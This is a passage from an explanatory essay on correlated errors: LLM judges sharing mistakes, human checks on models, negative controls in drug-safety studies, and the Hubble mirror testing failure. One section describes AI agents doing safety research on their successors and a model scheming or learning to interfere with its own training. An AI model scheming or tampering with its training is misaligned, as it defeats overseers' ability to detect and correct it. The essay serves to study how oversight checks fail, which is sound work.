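Redundancy was still worthwhile in the experiment. According to the figures in the reply, single programs failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, and groups of three failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the groups of three would have failed about once per million inputs. Voting made the software roughly 17 times more reliable, but a designer who assumed independence would have expected an improvement of more than 600 times. Butler and Finelli add in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

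### Language models that share mistakes

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports renewed interest in writing many versions of a program, now that language models have made it cheap. Developers also have language models check one another's work. Both practices depend on the models making different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

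Mistakes shared by a judge model and the model it grades can create offsetting errors. A judge that uses its own answers as the answer key passes a wrong answer when it made the same mistake, and fails a right answer when it got the question wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. For a model about as accurate as the judge, the false passes and false failures should roughly cancel, so a developer who validated the judge on such a model might think the judge is accurate.

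Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Smaller open-weight models were right about 66% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models.

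When two judges have different error rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the probability that both are wrong, in the general form given by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, is

*m*₁*m*₂ + φ·√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)·*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Applied to a leading model with an error rate of 8%, this gives approximately:

| Second judge | Its error rate | φ | Both wrong | Only the second judge wrong |
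|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 8% | 0.56 | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| A small open-weight model | 34% | 0.07 | 3.6% | 30.4% |

The weaker judge exposes more of the leading model's errors, but it also wrongly disputes about 30% of the verdicts. Using it may still be worthwhile if a missed fault could be catastrophic and someone has the capacity to review every disputed verdict.

On a set of safety comparisons, the three leading models were right only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Given those figures, two of them would agree on the wrong response in about 21% of comparisons.

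Adding judges helps little when their errors are correlated. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they provide about as much information as *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, no number of judges would be equivalent to more than 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. The reference answers were majority votes among 100 people on questions where people often disagree, so some of these shared "errors" may be defensible readings, but Kohli found the same pattern on other tasks.

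Choosing models from different families does not reliably prevent them from sharing errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than its family.

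Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, each model's answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

### What a person adds

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) compared people with models on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Errors by people and models had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for errors by Sonnet and Google's Gemini. On held-out questions, a person and a model were both wrong 21–22% of the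 time, while the two models were both wrong 25% of the time.

The difference is modest on questions this hard. If each check missed only 10% of faults and the correlations stayed the same, a person and a model would both miss 4.7% of faults, and two models would both miss 6.4%.

People were less useful as a check after seeing a model's suggestions. When Sonnet was wrong, unassisted people were right 36.7% of the time, but people given a list of its candidate answers were right only 20.6% of the time. A second method of assistance, using Gemini, produced a similar drop. Overall human accuracy barely changed with either method, because people with assistance agreed with the models more often when the models were right. Someone who measured only overall accuracy would have missed the drop. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the assistance caused the change.

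Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that an imperfect AI can still make a laboratory safer by noticing hazards that people overlook. In one example, a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. Radpour multiplies these to get a joint miss rate of 6%, which assumes that the errors are uncorrelated, though Radpour recognises that the benefit depends on the correlation being weak. With a correlation of 0.41, the joint rate would be 13.5%, and adding the AI would reduce missed hazards by only about half as much as the multiplication suggests.

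A developer who wants one model to check another should therefore measure how often both are wrong about the same answer, using answers that people have labelled without seeing either model's verdict. If a different kind of check is possible, such as running the code, it may be more useful than adding a third or fourth model.

### Ten papers with one assumption

Shared errors can also distort a whole body of research. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do the safety research on their successors. Suppose the agents write ten papers, each offering evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Even if every paper is competent, confidence in the overall conclusion could be far too high, because an error in the theory would affect all ten.

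Using invented numbers, suppose a model is initially as likely as not to be scheming, and each reassuring paper halves the odds that it is. Ten independent papers would reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the papers' shared theory is false, in which case all ten would look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. The probability of scheming is then about 9%.

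Bowkis and colleagues identify several sources of such correlation: the agents may share weights and training data, the human reviewers may share biases, and the papers may share methods. They expect automated research to make the problem worse, partly because it will produce more papers with more hidden connections. Comparing papers in pairs would not be enough, because groups of papers can depend on each other even when no two are correlated. The correlations can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, all the papers that had ruled this out could become wrong at once.

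### Known answers in drug research

Drug-safety researchers have a similar problem when they use medical records. Records cover far more patients than trials do, but doctors choose who gets which drug, so differences between patients can look like effects of the drug. The RCT-DUPLICATE project, which Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues reported in 2023, compared the results of studies based on such records with those of randomised trials.

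The team tried to reproduce 32 trials using American insurance claims. For each, it selected patients who resembled the trial's participants, matched those taking the drug with similar patients taking the comparison treatment, and chose the analysis before looking at the outcomes. The database results had a correlation of 0.82 with the trial results, and 66% of them fell within the corresponding trial's confidence interval. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the data could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. The team divided the trials this way in an exploratory analysis after the main one, so these figures may somewhat overstate the contrast.

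A database study can match a trial because opposite biases cancel. Suppose a drug cuts heart attacks by 20%, a risk ratio of 0.80. In the database, doctors prefer to give the drug to healthier patients, which multiplies the ratio by 0.9, and many patients stop taking it, which multiplies the ratio by 1.11. The study therefore reports about 0.80, the same as the trial. If researchers then use the same method in a setting where doctors have no such preference, only the second bias remains and they get 0.89.

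The trial may be wrong too. ROCKET AF, with its faulty meter, was among the 32.

A negative control is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect, so the correct ratio is known to be 1. In the example, a negative control would give 0.9, because giving the drug to healthier patients still distorts the comparison, but stopping the drug makes no difference to an outcome it never influenced. Since only one of the two biases affects the control, its result reveals that they were offsetting each other.

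Lisa Jackson and colleagues used this idea in 2006 to test studies of flu vaccine in people aged 65 and over. During the flu season, vaccinated people were 44% less likely to die than unvaccinated people. Before the season, when the vaccine could not yet have prevented flu deaths, they were 61% less likely to die. Much of the apparent benefit must have arisen because healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated.

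One negative control might come out right by luck, so researchers use dozens. In 2014 Martijn Schuemie and colleagues applied the designs of three published drug-safety studies to sets of drugs not believed to cause the outcome being studied. If the designs had been unbiased, about 5% of these comparisons would have been statistically significant, but the actual share was much higher.

The researchers used the errors on the controls to correct later results. If the logarithms of the control ratios have an average bias of μ and a spread of τ beyond random error, a new log ratio *y* with standard error *s* has a corrected test statistic of

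*z* = (*y* − μ) / √(*s*² + τ²)

For a ratio of 1.3, *y* is 0.26. With *s* = 0.1, the uncorrected *z* is 2.6, which most journals would call significant. If μ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the corrected *z* is 0.7. The spread τ matters even when μ is zero, because large biases in opposite directions can average out across the controls. Schuemie and colleagues applied their correction to the published literature and estimated that at least 54% of the findings reported as significant were not.

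A negative control reveals a bias only if the bias affects the control as well as the outcome of interest. In the heart attack example, it does not reveal bias from patients who stop taking the drug. An AI developer can use answers that are certain to be harmless as a negative control. Mixing several hundred of them into an evaluation would measure how often the grader flags harmless answers as harmful, but not how often it misses harmful ones.

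### When two measurements disagree

When two measurements disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of methods for deciding whether to believe a person or a model. Even the best decision rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always using the better source. Averaging the measurements often doesn't help either. If one instrument shows no error in the Hubble mirror and another shows an error of 0.4 wavelengths, the average of 0.2 is wrong whichever instrument is right.

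People look harder for faults in results they dislike, and they can usually find a respectable reason to discard an inconvenient measurement. Finding a fault is therefore not enough. They also need to check whether it is large enough to explain the disagreement. At Perkin-Elmer, the other instruments really were less thoroughly checked, and one of them, the inverse corrector, did contain an error, but it was too small to explain the disagreement.

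Evaluators should also look for the explanation that needs the fewest faults. The reflective device disagreed with two instruments of different designs, and both comparisons showed the same kind of distortion. One fault in the reflective device explained both disagreements, whereas if the device were accurate, each of the other instruments would need a separate fault.

Disagreements between two measurements are easier to act on if the developer decides beforehand how large a difference will require an investigation. When Perkin-Elmer made the Hubble Space Telescope's mirror, its procedures mostly did not specify what a correct test result should look like, so inexperienced staff could not recognise a bad one. If an automated grader finds harm in 2% of answers and human reviewers find it in 6%, a new reviewer can reread the disputed answers without knowing who gave which verdict. The new reviewer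 should also read a sample of the answers on which both agreed, because any errors the grader and the human reviewers share will be among those.

The dispute should go to somebody who is not responsible for the deadline. Some of Perkin-Elmer's staff were deeply worried by the conflicting data, but NASA found no sign that anyone had formally raised these concerns outside their division. Eastman Kodak had made a spare mirror for the telescope and tested it with two null correctors of its own design, but nobody used the spare or Kodak's instruments to check the mirror that went into space.
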